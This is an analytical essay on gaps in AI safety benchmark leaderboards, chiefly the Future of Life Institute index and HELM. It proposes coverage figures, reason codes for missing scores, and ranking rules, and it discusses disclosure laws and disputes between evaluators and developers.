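New laws require some disclosure about testing, but not in a form that would fill a comparison table. The Future of Life Institute cites a requirement in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, which are in force or due to take effect. A large developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must summarize, among other things, "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

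A developer could satisfy that clause with a paragraph that names no benchmark and gives no score. Two developers could both comply without having a single test in common. The clause would still help explain some gaps, because readers would learn whether outsiders had tested a model.

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deals more with the quality of testing. The International Network notes that the code requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. Signatories also promise not to store or analyze the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' test runs without permission. Neither rule sets a common list of tests.

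Companies' current disclosures about outside testing suggest that the new reports could be uneven. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), OpenAI named the evaluators with which it has no financial ties and distinguished several arrangements for publishing their findings. Google DeepMind described its checks on evaluators' independence. Both companies have the final say over what their own reports include from outside evaluations. FLI recorded only that xAI's model documentation didn't specify any outside testing.

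Scale AI tested Meta's Muse Spark before release for resistance to harmful requests, and Handshake AI tested the model's robustness against jailbreaks. HarmBench measures much the same behavior, but Muse Spark's HarmBench cell is empty because nobody published a comparable result.

To fill in a table comparing companies, a regulator would have to specify the tests, their versions and the conditions for running them. In their study of social-impact reporting, Reuel and colleagues recommend mandatory transparency for developers and shared infrastructure for collecting outsiders' results, which would achieve part of this. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models overfit to widely distributed tests, so if the law required a list of public tests, scores on them might improve faster than safety did. A regulator could keep the questions secret, but would then have to run the tests or appoint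 someone to do it.

### Eight items to print with a table

None of the standards described above fully covers missing results in a leaderboard. The list below combines their relevant rules with items based on problems in the FLI and HELM tables.

| Item | Problem it addresses | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage for each model and each test | Muse Spark has no scores and Qwen lacks one | Existing practice on some leaderboards |
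| Exact model version and test date | Older or smaller models stood in for two flagships on AIR-Bench | International Network |
| A reason code for each gap | "Not available" doesn't explain Muse Spark's missing scores | Inferred from the gaps in FLI's tables |
| Separate marks for a real zero, a failed run, a refusal and a test not attempted | Gemini's 0.00 on BBQ may be a failed run | Partly from the International Network's rule on failure modes |
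| The rule for averages with missing scores | Qwen's average leaves out a test that most models do badly on | OECD |
| Ranks under at least two rules | Qwen is fifth or seventh, depending on the rule | OECD, except for the minimum of two |
| How the publisher chose the models | Mistral's absence from the winter index was easy to overlook | Inferred from that case |
| When the evaluator will retest | GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max never got the HELM Safety scores they lacked | Inferred from that case |

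Coverage is the easiest item to produce. If r(i, j) is 1 when model i has a result on test j and 0 when it doesn't, then for a table of N models and T tests:

- coverage of model i = [r(i, 1) + … + r(i, T)] / T
- coverage of test j = [r(1, j) + … + r(N, j)] / N

Some leaderboards already report a coverage figure for the whole table. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk*, which rates how reliable AI benchmarks are, lists 26 subjects, 7 items and "100% of cells evaluated" above its table. Its color key includes a separate entry for unobserved cells. However, a coverage figure is useful only if readers can tell what the publisher counted, and the *BenchRisk* page describes its 26 rows as AI models even though the scores are for the reliability of benchmarks.

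A publisher can combine the reason codes and the separate marks into one set. Something like this would cover the cases in earlier sections:

- Not attempted: the evaluator had access but didn't run the test.
- Access not requested.
- Access requested but not granted, with the date of the request.
- Run failed: a technical fault left no usable answers.
- Refused: the model declined to answer, and the scoring rule makes no allowance for that.
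- Not scorable: the model answered, but the software or judge couldn't score the answers.
- Result not public.
- Unknown.

A real score of zero needs no code, but a publisher that has confirmed that a zero is real should say so. Refusals need a separate code because their meaning depends on the test. Refusing is usually the right response on HarmBench but would count as a wrong answer on BBQ.

A table can look complete even when a judge has left some answers unrated, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in HELM Safety's trials. The publisher could print the share of answers that received a score whenever it is below 100%.

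Reporting a model's rank under two rules is most informative when the rules make different assumptions. The available-test average and the common-test average are a good pair, because neither requires estimating missing scores and any disagreement between them is due to those missing scores. A publisher that prefers to fill in missing scores could add the rank under worst-case filling. For a model with few results, a range of ranks would show the uncertainty better than any single rank.

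### The list applied to FLI's July tables

The table below applies the eight items to the four benchmark tables in the July edition of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) index. FLI doesn't publish coverage figures, so the ones here are counts of the published entries.

| Item | HELM Safety, AIR-Bench, TrustLLM and CAIS tables, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Coverage of the averages | 32 of 36 (89%). Muse Spark has none of its four, and every other model has all four. |
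| Coverage of the CAIS table | 47 of 54 scores (87%). By model: seven have 6 of 6, Qwen has 5 and Muse Spark has 0. By test: Agent Red Teaming has 7 of 9, and each of the others has 8. |
| Model version and test date | Model names and retrieval dates (14 to 31 May) are present. Test dates and settings: not stated. |
| Reason for each gap | Not stated |
| Separate marks | "Not available" and "N/A" appear without definitions. The meaning of Gemini's 0.00: not stated. |
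| Rule for averages with missing scores | Not stated. The figures imply that FLI or its sources skipped missing scores. |
| Ranks under two rules | Not stated. Qwen is 5th of 8 on available tests and 7th on common tests (calculated). |
| How FLI chose the models | The criteria for companies are present. How FLI identified each company's flagship: not stated. |
| When the evaluators will retest | Not stated |

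A single coverage figure would hide which models the missing scores belong to. Excluding averages, the four tables contain 167 of 189 possible scores, or 88%. Muse Spark accounts for 21 of the 22 missing scores, which leaves no scores for Meta. The other eight models have 167 of their 168 scores, or 166 if Gemini's zero is treated as a failed run. Anthropic and OpenAI have no missing scores, so the gaps don't affect comparisons between them.

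The evidence for a single company sometimes covers different model versions. All four benchmark tables use Grok 4.3 for xAI, but the evidence on fine-tuning and privacy is for Grok 4.2, and the outside testing is for Grok 4.1. Alibaba and Z.ai also have newer models in the benchmark tables than elsewhere. A panelist grading xAI on Current Harms therefore combined evidence about two different models. FLI prints the model names, so a careful reader can spot the mismatch, but a note about it would be more reliable.

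Stating the averaging rule would also help readers find mistakes. On AIR-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.81, 0.83, 0.82 and 0.85 in the four risk categories, yet its published average is 0.77, which is lower than any weighting of those scores could produce. FLI describes the average as a mean over individual tests, so it may cover a different set of answers from the category scores. Alternatively, someone may have copied a number wrongly. If 0.77 is wrong, Gemini's true average could be higher than DeepSeek's 0.78.

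HELM is in maintenance mode, so Muse Spark's missing scores on HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, two of the four benchmarks, will probably stay missing there. The accurate entry under retesting for both may be "none planned". If someone else ran the tests, FLI would need to mark the results as coming from a different evaluator.

Most of this would fit in a short note. For the CAIS table, it could read:

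> This scorecard has 47 of 54 possible scores. Muse Spark has no scores, and Qwen3.6-max-preview has no Agent Red Teaming score. The reasons are unknown. Qwen's average covers the other five tests. Qwen ranks fifth of eight models by published average, but seventh on the five tests that all eight took. The results were retrieved on 15 May 2026. The test dates are unknown, and no retest has been announced.

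### What it would cost

Most of the items take almost no work, because the publisher already has the information or can calculate it. Coverage and ranks take a few lines of code. For reason codes, someone has to ask why results are missing, but far fewer times than the number of empty cells suggests. Five answers would explain all 22 gaps in FLI's tables: one about Muse Spark from the team running each benchmark, and another from CAIS about Qwen.

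Assigning a code to each missing result takes more work as the table grows, but it stays manageable if the list of models and tests is fixed. HELM's first edition would have needed about 19 codes, since 4% of its core results were missing. Nobody could assign codes to the millions of empty model-test pairs in a repository like Every Eval Ever.

Evaluators may still neglect simple documentation. *Evaluation Cards* found that 96.5% of the results it examined lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as a setting or a prompt. It also notes that forms filled in by hand duplicate work and are not widely used. Its own system extracts what it can from existing records and accepts incomplete entries.

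Testing software could fill in part of a coverage report. It can log that a run crashed or that a model returned empty text, and the International Network suggests automatically searching answers for the phrases that models use when they refuse. People would still need to check a sample of these labels and add the reasons that software can't detect, such as an unanswered request for access.

Retesting is expensive, so a small evaluator may have to choose between filling an old gap and testing a new model. The network calls it an open question what evaluators with few resources should prioritize. The priorities for documentation are clearer. Stating the averaging rule and marking failed runs should come first, because they would resolve the two most confusing entries in FLI's tables, Qwen's 56.32 and Gemini's 0.00, without any new tests.

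The Future of Life Institute (FLI) compiles results that others produced, so it may not know why a score is missing. But its company survey shows that asking can help. On outside testing before release, FLI lists "No public mention" for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, none of which answered the survey. Z.ai did answer, and FLI records that the company had commissioned no such testing. FLI could add a question about missing benchmark results to the next survey.

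### Disputes over reason codes

An evaluator that uses a code such as "access refused" is accusing the developer, who has good reason to contest it if readers or publishers treat refusal as a bad sign. The evaluator isn't neutral either, because it may prefer to blame the developer for a gap caused by its own lack of time or money.

Some cases would be hard to classify even if everyone were honest. Suppose an evaluator keeps its test questions secret so that developers can't train on them, and asks a developer not to store the prompts. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it offers this on request, but can't always do so for new models before release. If the developer couldn't agree and the evaluator decided not to run the test, the developer could say that it had offered access, and the evaluator could say that the terms were unacceptable.

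Codes that describe events are easier to defend than codes that describe motives. Both sides can check "requested 3 April, no reply by 15 May", whereas "refused" requires a judgment about what silence means. The publisher could send the codes to developers before publication, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index does with its scores, and print any reply next to the code. If the two accounts still conflict, the publisher can enter "disputed", and any penalty for refusal should wait until the facts are settled.

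Confidentiality agreements are harder to work around. OpenAI's evaluators need its approval to publish pre-release test results, and some evaluators, including government bodies, prefer to keep their full findings private. Such an evaluator might not be able to disclose even that a result exists, and would have to enter "unknown" despite knowing why the result is missing from the scorecard.
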